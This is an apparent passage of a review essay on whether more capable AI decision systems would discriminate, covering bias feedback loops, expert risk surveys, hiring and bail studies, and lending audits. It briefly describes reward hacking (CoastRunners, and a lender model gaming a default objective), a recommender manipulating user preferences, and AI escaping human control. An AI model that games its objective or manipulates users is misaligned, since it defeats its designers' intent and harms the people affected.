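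Neither article argues directly that bias would survive an increase in capability. The closest Chan and colleagues come is their discussion of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. They cite research in which larger models or longer training led to sudden increases in this behaviour, because a more capable system is better at finding loopholes. An AI lender rewarded only for avoiding defaults might similarly learn to refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods.

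Another possible support is the orthogonality thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that, under this thesis, an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. If that is right, intelligence alone would not make a system's goal fair or unfair, and a more capable system might be better at pursuing a fair goal if its developers had set one. Reward hacking and the orthogonality thesis therefore show how bias could persist, but they do not show that it will.

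These works also give little support for the premise about shared models. Bohdal and colleagues imagine "a whole ecosystem of AI models" that are biased against the same group, but these could be different models, one for hiring and another for sentencing, which would not be a monoculture. Chan and colleagues give an example closer to a monoculture, a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. It suggests that one program can influence many landlords, although the people it harmed were tenants in general and not a protected group.

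Bohdal and colleagues use an example from criminal justice to explain how outcomes become training data. Suppose a sentencing program is biased against one group and its members receive longer prison terms. Long terms make it harder to return to ordinary life, so more of the group's members reoffend, and the next version of the program is trained on those records. The bank in the loan example never discovers that the people it refused would have repaid, but the court's records could be perfectly accurate, because the program's mistake would have helped to create the difference it predicted.

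They cite two studies in which models made decisions more biased than those in their training data. This evidence supports one round of the loop, but they also assume that bias compounds over later rounds as interest does, which needs a separate test. Their first recommendation, made in 2023, is that researchers develop a "science of iterative bias amplification", and they suggest starting with simulations. They therefore thought that the argument's central mechanism still needed much more study.

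Deployed systems give better support to the claim that discrimination is hard to detect and reverse. Bohdal and colleagues observe that COMPAS, the health-care algorithm and the mortgage systems had been in use for years before anyone exposed their biases. By then, an institution may have built other software around the system or have too few staff to replace it. Corrections can also fail, because most methods for making a model fairer work only while new cases resemble the training data. A correction that succeeds at one hospital may fail at another with different patients or scanners. Amsterdam's Smart Check had this problem when its developers moved from old investigations to new applicants.

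Outsiders also usually cannot tell from public documents whether a company has done anything about discrimination. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for statements about 24 AI risks. Companies acknowledged discrimination more often than any other risk, with 41 of the 100 mentioning it, including 11 of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI. Although 71 companies described some measure against AI risks, they rarely said which risk it addressed.

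### From biased decisions to social unrest

Bohdal and colleagues wrote for a Stanford conference on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. They begin with a group that several systems treat badly at once. Its members get worse jobs, less credit, longer sentences for the same crimes and poorer medical care. These losses reinforce each other, since poor health makes it harder to study or hold a job. Over many years the group becomes marginalised. Smaller failures add to its members' anger. If face recognition at an office door keeps failing to recognise a worker, it may remind her that software could also have treated her unfairly in more serious matters.

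The group then protests, and the outcome depends on whether institutions can respond. An agency without the money or staff for an alternative may keep the system running with only minor changes. Bohdal and colleagues think that some of the people it harms may then turn to violence. By this point biased AI is one of several sources of tension, and they expect climate change to be another. Their main example is Syria, where researchers think a severe drought contributed to the 2011 uprising, which led to a long civil war. They also name the French Revolution, the Indian independence movement and the Arab Spring as cases in which inequality or marginalisation probably played a part. They conclude that severe unrest in many countries could endanger civilisation.

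Bohdal and colleagues describe their subject as "the danger of AI that has already become commonplace", and their account does not involve superintelligence. They contrast this danger with that of highly intelligent AI whose goals conflict with human values, and think both deserve attention. Applying their feedback loop to more capable systems would first require showing that those systems would still be biased.

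The later steps of the account are much weaker than the early ones. Software caused none of the uprisings Bohdal and colleagues cite, which show at most that marginalised groups sometimes revolt. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal led to lawsuits, official inquiries and compensation. The victims could turn to courts, journalists and members of parliament, and both governments could change course. Bohdal and colleagues describe a society in which those remedies have failed, but they have no example of biased software producing one. They do not regard this outcome as inevitable, and they recommend monitoring AI systems after deployment and creating large artificial datasets, mostly at public expense, on which developers could train fairer models.

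### Systems that choose their own steps

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. The last column below applies each characteristic to an imaginary recruiting system.

| Characteristic | Degree to which the system… | In recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it | The employer asks for ten good engineers and gives no criteria |
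| Directness of impact | affects the world without a human stepping in | The system sends out the rejections itself |
| Goal-directedness | acts as if its purpose were a measurable objective | It tries to maximise the share of recruits who stay for two years |
| Long-term planning | makes decisions that depend on each other over time, or predicts far ahead | It chooses where to advertise now in order to shape next year's applicants |

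Their example is a review of research on some topic. Someone using a search engine chooses the search terms, decides which papers to read and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. This saves the user work, but also removes their chance to say which papers are relevant.

Chan and colleagues see their work as continuing research on automated decision-making, but they emphasise systems that receive a task without detailed instructions, and they look ahead to systems that make many decisions over a long period in an open-ended environment. Earlier researchers had paid little attention to such systems because few were in public use in 2023. That has changed quickly. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues in their study of companies.

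A conventional recruiting program ranks the applications it receives, and an auditor can compare how it ranks men and women. An agentic system also decides where to advertise and whom to contact. If it learns that people from certain universities tend to stay longer and advertises only there, it may exclude a protected group before anyone applies, and its rankings of those who do apply could still look fair.

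Chan and colleagues call a harm systemic if it is embedded throughout society, and delayed if it appears some time after its cause. Such harms can come from decisions that each seem trivial. For example, a system that recommends videos may have an incentive to change users' preferences if its developers train it to hold users' attention over a long period. Explaining one recommendation would not reveal the overall plan. Explaining one decision would be similarly inadequate if a lender's or employer's system made thousands of connected decisions.

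The article includes unfair hiring among the systemic and delayed harms that other researchers had already studied, but most of its own analysis is about power. People might hand over decisions little by little until they could no longer control the systems making them, or a small group of developers and investors might gain control over much of society. The article gives good reasons to think that discrimination by agentic systems would be harder to trace, but no evidence that it would widen the gaps between groups.

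Some critics regard such forecasts as hype. Researchers have often overestimated the pace of progress, and Chan and colleagues admitted that AI still struggled with long tasks in 2023. But they argued that larger models and more data would probably make systems noticeably more agentic even without a major technical breakthrough. Agents have become more capable since then, which has supported their argument.

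Chan and colleagues also considered the argument by Raji and colleagues that much deployed AI does not work. Such failures might discourage companies from adopting more agentic systems, but they thought this barrier weak because companies had repeatedly deployed faulty systems under pressure from investment and exaggerated claims, often harming marginalised groups.

A different objection is that predicting more powerful AI makes it seem inevitable and lets its makers escape responsibility. Chan and colleagues answer that someone can campaign to ban a use of AI while also studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They also argue that calling a system an agent does not excuse its owner. In their view, companies should be responsible for the systems they use, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

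### Risks that accumulate

The path from discrimination to social collapse in Bohdal and colleagues' article is an example of what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative risk. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates humanity because people might switch it off or their bodies contain useful material. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

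Kasirzadeh argues a catastrophe could also develop gradually. Many smaller harms would weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust between people, until a shock that a healthy society could have survived caused permanent collapse. She lists seven groups of such harms, including discrimination and hate speech. The others include misinformation, surveillance, and environmental and economic damage.

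Kasirzadeh's hypothesis challenges the division between research on safety and research on ethics. In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing discrimination could also make an existential catastrophe less likely.

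The hypothesis is difficult to test because it depends on thresholds beyond which society could not recover, and Kasirzadeh leaves others to estimate them. Discrimination is also only one of the harms she lists, so a collapse could occur without any increase in it. Her argument, like that of Bohdal and colleagues, is about what discrimination might lead to, not whether more intelligent systems would discriminate more. In her superintelligence scenarios, the danger is to humanity as a whole rather than to one group within it.

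She also notes that little research has explored how existential risks relate to ethical ones. Anyone who wants to show that a superintelligent decision-maker would discriminate has to combine arguments made for other purposes and add the missing premise about capability.

### What experts believe

A recent survey offers some evidence of how seriously people who study AI risks take discrimination. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks as in their study of companies. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Experts judged the severity only of risks they knew about, and 100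 of them claimed expertise in the risk of "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation".

Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments took no new precautions against AI risks, and again on the assumption that they took "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Two of these definitions are especially relevant to discrimination:

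| Level | Financial loss (US dollars) | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
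| 5. Catastrophic | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Systemic oppression on a global scale |

Even with pragmatic precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 5% for every risk and stayed above 10% for five. Discrimination was not one of those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. When the experts assumed no new precautions, the five risks with the highest expected severity also did not include discrimination. They were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

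The estimated 5% to 10% chance covers very different outcomes, because "catastrophic" includes more than a million deaths, global oppression, and financial losses above $100 billion. One expert thought it would be hard for pragmatic measures to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years. The same expert cited the persecution of the Uyghurs in China as a case of a government deliberately using AI to discriminate. The estimates therefore combine state repression with the accumulated cost of unfair decisions on jobs, insurance and loans.

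The levels are also hard to compare. A loss of $200 million and apartheid-like conditions both count as severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

Expected severity has a similar weakness. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, defines it as the average of the five levels, weighted by the points given to each. Another expert gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm, 30 for severe harm and none for catastrophe, so the expected severity is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. The five highest-ranked risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49, so an expert can score discrimination nearly as high as those risks without giving any points to catastrophe.

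All these percentages measure belief, not frequency. A bank that reports a 10% default rate among borrowers with a certain score has counted the defaults. Nobody can do the same for catastrophic discrimination caused by AI between 2025 and 2030, because that period will happen only once and has not ended. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief. An average of 8% might mean that every expert thought the chance was 8%, or that eight experts in a hundred were certain of a catastrophe and the others considered it impossible.

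The experts may also be more worried than other informed people, because they chose to take part in a survey about AI risks and judged the risks closest to their own work. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records did.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, has 115 incidents in the category of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. This count leaves out cases that nobody noticed or reported, and calculating a rate would also require the number of decisions that AI systems made.

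One expert said that many developers switch on the bias detector supplied by their cloud provider and trust it to work. If so, companies with different models could still miss the same biases, which would strengthen the premise about repeated errors.

In another comment, on the related risk that AI works less well for some groups than for others, an expert asked whether respondents should count all the harm a system causes or only the harm it adds compared with a world without AI. This question affects the whole survey. The expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, abandoning the formula might not save them.

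## The view that better algorithms would discriminate less than people

When an institution abandons a biased program, a person usually makes the decision instead. Some economists and legal scholars therefore compare software with the recruiters, judges and loan officers it would replace. They accept that COMPAS and the health-care algorithm treated people unfairly, but argue that people discriminate too and that a program's bias is easier to find and remove. They conclude that moving decisions to well-built software could narrow the gaps between groups.

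### How employers treat identical applicants

Some of the best evidence of human discrimination comes from paired audits of employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent résumés from invented applicants in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They adapted real résumés and used Massachusetts birth records to choose first names that were far more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black name and the other a white name.

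Across 4,870 résumés, employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name helped about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names, a rise that could be due to chance.

Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. The experiment did not measure how many of these applicants would have got the job, and Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that some employers may not have noticed the names. It also left out jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

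*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes a much larger experiment. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. About 24% of applicants heard back within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. This gap is smaller than the one in Boston and Chicago, but the employers were different, so the two results do not show that discrimination declined.

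With so many applications per company, Kline and colleagues could also compare companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

These companies took applications through websites, so software may have screened some of them before a recruiter did. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with which firm supplied the website, and thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some employers discriminated more than others. Software could still have contributed to the average gap. Companies that called applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps than those that called from many places. This suggests that consistent procedures reduce discrimination,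 which is one reason to expect software to help, although centralised companies may differ in other ways.

### The case for inspecting a program

Even with 83,000 applications, Kline and colleagues could confidently identify only 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and they could not tell which individual rejections were due to race. A recruiter can give an acceptable reason for almost any rejection, and may sincerely believe it.

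Sendhil Mullainathan, who had co-directed the Boston and Chicago experiment, later wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein. The paper argues that software could make such discrimination easier to prove. It calls the difficulty of regulating discrimination "fundamentally one of attribution", meaning that someone has to work out where a gap came from. The possible sources are easier to separate in a program. Its builders choose an outcome to predict, the information it may use and the past cases it learns from. An algorithm then turns those choices into a rule for scoring new people.

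Each choice can leave a record for an auditor to examine. In the loan example, the auditor could ask why the bank chose to predict repayment within two years instead of five. The auditor could then remove postcodes from the data, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. The auditor could also change a single detail in a refused application, such as a previous address, and run it again. Nobody can run the same test on a loan officer, who will remember the first application and may know that someone is watching.

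The four scholars call it "naïve – even dangerous" to confuse "algorithmic" with "objective". They describe algorithms as extremely sensitive to their builders' choices, so they want regulators to concentrate on the builders.

The health-care algorithm probably supports their argument best, because Mullainathan and his colleagues could trace its bias to the target once a hospital gave them access to its records. But few companies allow such access, as the woman who sued over her SCHUFA score found. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms using psychology, points out that courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, although outsiders do not know which variables it uses or how it combines them. Those defendants could hardly question the program more easily than they could question a judge.

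### The New York bail simulation

If people predict badly, a better predictor might reduce both discrimination and the harm from their mistakes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this with Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using about 555,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an American bail hearing usually takes two to five minutes, after which the judge detains the defendant, sets conditions such as cash bail, or allows release without conditions. New York law required judges to consider whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They found that judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm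 rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed a court date.

The algorithm's other choices were harder to judge. If it recommended releasing someone the judge had jailed, nobody could observe whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and the bank in the loan example faces it too.

The researchers partly solved this problem by using the fact that courts assigned cases to judges largely by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of those released miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of another 100 and 15 of those released miss court. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and jails the riskiest 10. If 7 of those 10 were among the 18 who missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 missed court. The algorithm has then jailed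 as many people as the strict judge, with 4 fewer missed court dates, and the comparison uses only actual outcomes. In New York, this method showed that the algorithm could choose which additional defendants to jail better than the stricter judges did.

The best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm decided every case. For this, the researchers also had to assume that the people judges jailed would have behaved like released people with similar records. In the simulation, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Nearly nine in ten of the people judges jailed were Black or Hispanic, so that reduction in jailing could free many people from both groups.

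The effect on racial gaps depended on the instructions the researchers gave the algorithm. The table compares three ways of jailing the same number of people.

| Who decides | Black share of those jailed | Missed court dates compared with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 57% | – |
| Algorithm, ranking by risk alone | 60% | 25% fewer |
| Algorithm, releasing the same share of each racial group | 49% | 23% fewer |

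When the algorithm ranked people by risk alone, the Black share of those jailed rose slightly. Requiring equal release rates across racial groups lowered that share by eight percentage points compared with the judges' decisions, while giving up only a small part of the gain in accuracy. Better prediction therefore made it possible to reduce the racial gap, but someone had to choose to do so, and a rule that takes race into account might face a legal challenge as disparate treatment.

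Other evidence from New York supports both sides, because an algorithm can predict better than judges and still treat similar people unequally. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported. But when economists studied how a sophisticated algorithm would treat New York defendants with the same underlying behaviour, they found that it discriminated against Black defendants, even though its training data did not include race.

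### Risk scores in real courts

The simulation also assumes that the algorithm makes the decision. In practice, courts usually give the score to a judge, who can ignore it.

Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from the state and found that judges changed the kinds of bail they set but released only slightly more people. This change faded as judges returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and crime before trial both increased. After allowing for regional differences in trends, she found no effect on racial gaps in detention, which critics had feared would widen. Kentucky therefore saw little of the benefit that the New York simulation had predicted.

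Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk scores depend heavily on how judges use them. Their research on sentencing in Virginia gives one reason why judges depart from a score. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so the program gives them higher scores. But many judges consider the young less blameworthy and sentence them more leniently. Such a judge may understand the risk and have another aim besides preventing crime. The same could be true of some decisions that the New York simulation counted as mistakes.

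Scores can also give judges political protection. Albright (2024) compared bail decisions in Kentucky made with and without an algorithm's explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright argues that judges face less blame when someone they release is later arrested for a violent crime, because they can point to the recommendation. Software can thus change decisions without giving judges any new information about the defendant.

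That protection need not benefit everyone equally. In an earlier study of Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. This does not necessarily contradict Stevenson's result, since Albright examined the first bail decision and Stevenson examined whether people stayed in jail. In Broward County, the racial gap in confinement widened after judges began seeing COMPAS scores.

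Supporters of automation can argue that these results count against judges, and that courts should give better scores more authority. But if a court always followed its program, it would remove the judge's leniency towards young people as well as the judge's prejudice, and nobody would catch the program's errors at the hearing.

### Conventional machine learning in lending

The effects of letting software decide alone are easier to see in lending. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, uses American mortgage records to compare two ways of predicting default. One is logistic regression, a traditional statistical method. The other is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can detect more complicated patterns.

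The new method predicted default more accurately overall, but the benefits were uneven. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers reported that the random forest gave about 65% of white and Asian borrowers a lower estimated risk of default than the old method had, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In their model of how lenders would respond, differences in interest rates between the groups increased.

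A flexible model might work out a borrower's race from other details and use it. Fuster and colleagues thought this explained only a small part of the result, and that most of it came from the model's ability to fit complicated relationships between permitted facts and default. If so, removing every obvious proxy for race would do little to prevent the result. However, they compared new software with old, so their results do not show whether either would treat borrowers more fairly than a loan officer would.

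Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues came closer to that comparison in a 2022 study of mortgage lending. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. At online "fintech" lenders, this gap was similar to that at other lenders for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, but smaller for some government-insured loans. The comparison with human judgement is still incomplete, because traditional mortgage lenders also use software.

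An audit of one online lender shows how useful inspection can be and how much companies may limit it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans issued in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans without human involvement and without using race or sex. The lender could not legally collect this information, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

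Coots and colleagues compared lenders' profits across groups. Comparing default rates alone would have been misleading, because groups can differ in risk even when a lender treats them fairly. A lender that estimates risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, and should earn roughly the same from each group after losses. If it earns more from one group, it has probably charged that group too much.

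The lender earned an annual return of 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. So the software appeared to charge Black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much. Coots and colleagues checked whether the lender had aimed for lower returns from some groups, or whether some borrowers had shopped around more carefully, but neither explained the results.

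The researchers suspected that the lender's risk estimates were wrong, but the company would not give them its scores. They used the lender's variables to train their own model, which underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Borrowers' interest rates suggested that the lender's model made the same errors. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

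Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected the estimates for every group. The lender's approval rate would then have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black applicants, and it would have charged Black borrowers about 0.8 points more interest. Fair lending law forbids such a model because it is disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues thought the existing prices might amount to disparate impact, but they wrote before the CFPB rejected such claims in April 2026.

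The audit covers only one lender's prices, so it cannot show whether the lender wrongly refused people, and it has no human comparison group. But it found a cost to women that no individual borrower could have detected, and traced it to a likely cause, as one would expect from the inspectability argument. Part of that likely cause was the exclusion of race and sex, which lenders had adopted to protect against discrimination.

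### Whether the argument extends to language models

Mullainathan and his co-authors were writing about programs that predict a chosen outcome from recorded information about a person. A recruiter who asks a language model to rank 50 CVs is using a quite different kind of program. Some parts of the argument still apply to it, but others are much weaker.

An auditor can still rerun a case with one detail changed. With a language model, the auditor can submit thousands of CVs under different names in an afternoon, which is far easier than applying to 108 companies. Many researchers now run paired audits of this kind. The model may give different answers to the same request, so the auditor has to compare averages over many runs. The results apply only to the model version and request wording tested, and the auditor has to start again if the provider updates the model or the recruiter rewrites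 the request. Nobody can reconstruct last year's decisions unless the employer kept a record of both the version and the wording.

A faulty target is harder to find in a language model. Developers train the model to predict text, and then to give answers that people or other models rate highly, so an auditor has no single target to replace, as there was with the health-care algorithm's cost target. The recruiter may ask for "strong engineers", but what the model treats as strong depends on training that neither the recruiter nor the auditor can describe in detail. The recruiter's written request can still be useful evidence. For example, an older applicant's lawyer could cite a request for someone to join "a young, energetic team".

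Outsiders also cannot rebuild the strongest language models to find the source of a gap. Coots and colleagues could train a substitute for the lender's model on tens of thousands of loans. Only a few companies have the computing power to train one of the strongest language models, and they do not publish all the text they use. Removing one source of information and retraining is routine with a credit model, but impractical for almost everyone with these language models.

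A language model, like a recruiter, can explain its ranking fluently, but researchers dispute whether the model's stated reasons reflect what determined its answer. If they do not, the model shares one of the faults that made human discrimination hard to prove.

The data needed to compare an algorithm with people may also be missing. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that AI systems are now flexible enough to use in criminal justice, health care and finance. He asks how to evaluate them where people currently trust only human decision-makers, since the selective labels problem arises there again. Random assignment helped researchers get round this problem in New York, but employers do not usually assign applicants to recruiters at random. A paired audit could still show that a language model responds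 less to names than recruiters do, but not whether it chooses the better workers.

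## The view that fair outcomes are not enough

The other views mostly judge automated decisions by their results, such as how often the software is wrong and about whom. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a decision can wrong a person even when it is accurate and the results show no gap between groups. This wrong may not count as discrimination in either legal sense. But if these critics are right, a superintelligent decision-maker could pass every statistical test of fairness and still treat people unjustly.

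A thought experiment can test this idea. A court hands sentencing to a superhuman judge, an AI system that predicts whether an offender would commit another crime within two years of a short sentence. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, though no existing system is nearly that accurate and perhaps none could be. It sentences 2,000 people who have each stolen a phone, half from group A and half from group B. Anyone predicted to reoffend gets three years in prison, and everyone else gets three months. In each group of 1,000, 300 people would reoffend. The judge gives long sentences to 297 of them and to 7 of the 700 who would not. These figures are the same for both groups, so the judge meets all three measures of fairness from the loan example.

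### Which objections survive accuracy

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision on the prediction. They illustrate the term with college admissions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score applies a rule that people wrote, and one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers automates their judgement. A college would be using predictive optimization if it trained a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admitted those with the best predictions. COMPAS, the health-care algorithm and the superhuman judge all fit the definition. Robodebt does not, because it applied a fixed formula. A language model that ranks CVs is a borderline case, since its developers did not train it to predict how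 well new employees would perform.

Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and tested eight important ones against seven objections. They found evidence for every objection in every case, although all the evidence on a life-insurance program was partial or circumstantial. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the researchers argue that the systems fail by that standard. They conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can answer the objections.

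The superhuman judge delivers the accuracy that developers promise, which disposes of some objections but not others.

| Objection | Does it apply to the superhuman judge? |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Yes |
| The target differs from what people care about | Only if the judge predicts arrests instead of crimes |
| New cases differ from the training data | No, because its predictions stay accurate |
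| People's lives are hard to predict | No, by assumption |
| The system performs unequally across groups | Partly: its error rates are equal, but it leaves the causes of crime untouched |
| People cannot properly contest decisions | Yes, unless the court adds a way to do so |
| People learn to game the system | No, as long as its predictions stay accurate |

A court can know that a thief will steal again without knowing whether prison, drug treatment or a job would prevent it. Wang and colleagues think predictive systems push courts towards locking people up, because that aim is easier to turn into a prediction problem than rehabilitation is. A forecast can also help to make itself true, as *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* argues about predictions of high risk in unemployment. Long sentences could have the same effect in Bohdal and colleagues' example of a biased sentencing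 program.

### Judging people as individuals

A thief sentenced to three years might complain that the judge punished him for resembling other people. With current tools, that complaint is often justified. Wang and colleagues cite research by Hardt and Kim, who found that models in many fields predict barely better than a baseline that uses only people's circumstances, not their choices. They also cite Lum and colleagues, who found that predictions of missed court dates were very uncertain for individuals, so two defendants with the same true risk could be placed in very different risk groups. The superhuman judge would rarely make that mistake, because to be right 99% of the time it would have to detect most of what distinguishes this thief from others with the same age, address and record.

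The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave a more general reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that people who claim to judge individuals are generalising too. For example, a human judge who is lenient because the thief has a steady job relies on a belief about how people with steady jobs behave. If he is right, the court can only choose which generalisations to use, and the superhuman judge's are better.

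This reply does not answer the whole complaint, because a person's circumstances can matter for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system that imposes the same fine on every speeding driver, including one who is rushing to hospital to see a sick relative. The system is impartial but cannot be lenient. A more capable system could take the driver's explanation into account if its designers wanted it to. Accurate forecasts may also depend on facts that the thief did not choose, such as his parents' convictions. Better data will not settle whether a court may hold those facts against him, because that is a moral question.

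### Judging people on what they have done

All 2,000 people committed the same offence, but the judge gives 304 people in each group an extra 33 months for crimes they have not committed, and 7 of those 304 would never have committed one.

A defender of the judge can point out that courts already rely on forecasts. Bail hearings partly consider whether the defendant will return to court, and parole boards consider whether a prisoner is safe to release. But these decisions concern what may happen next, while punishment is a response to something that has already happened. Many human judges seem to recognise the difference. Judges in Virginia, for example, showed leniency to young offenders with high risk scores.

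Sentencing by forecast also removes a protection of ordinary criminal law, which is that people who want to stay out of prison can find out what the law forbids and obey it. The thief cannot avoid his extra 33 months by reforming, because he is already in prison when he would have had the chance. Wang and colleagues illustrate a related problem with the imaginary state of West Dakota, which lets teenagers drive only if a model rates their risk of an accident as low enough. Accidents fall at first, but parents can no longer plan when to buy a car or whether to move somewhere without a school bus, and rejected teenagers cannot find out why they were rejected.

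Many people object to basing punishment on forecasts because they believe offenders can change. That objection is weaker against a very accurate judge, whose predictions already account for who will change. But if punishment should depend on past conduct, then basing it on even a perfect forecast is wrong. This principle has much less force against a bank, because a loan is not a reward for good behaviour and a lender has an obvious reason to ask whether the borrower will repay.

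### Reasons that people can contest

Suppose the superhuman judge has confused the thief with another man of the same name. The thief needs to find out what information it used, show that the information is wrong, and get someone to reconsider. According to Wang and colleagues, none of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer this adequately. For example, errors in criminal records had produced wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants could not correct them. Explanations and appeals also cost money, which reduces the savings that make automation attractive. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) adds that when software tailors decisions to each person, people find it harder to compare their treatment with that of others, so they may never suspect discrimination.

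One reply is that human judges often give poor reasons and may not know their own motives. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) answers that a court can explain a decision without knowing the judge's motives. It can state which procedure the judge followed, what evidence the judge used, whether similar cases ended the same way, and who authorised the judge to decide. He thinks institutions could already explain software this way if they stopped using complexity and trade secrets as excuses.

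Another reply is that language models can produce reasons on request. A superhuman judge built on one could write a careful judgment in every case and answer the thief's questions about it. These reasons would help him only if they had determined the sentence. Contesting a reason is one way to check. If the judgment gives his debt to a drug dealer as the reason he will steal again, he can prove that he has paid it. If the forecast then stays the same, the debt was probably not the real reason. If the forecast depends on thousands of weak signals, there may be no true explanation short enough for him to contest.

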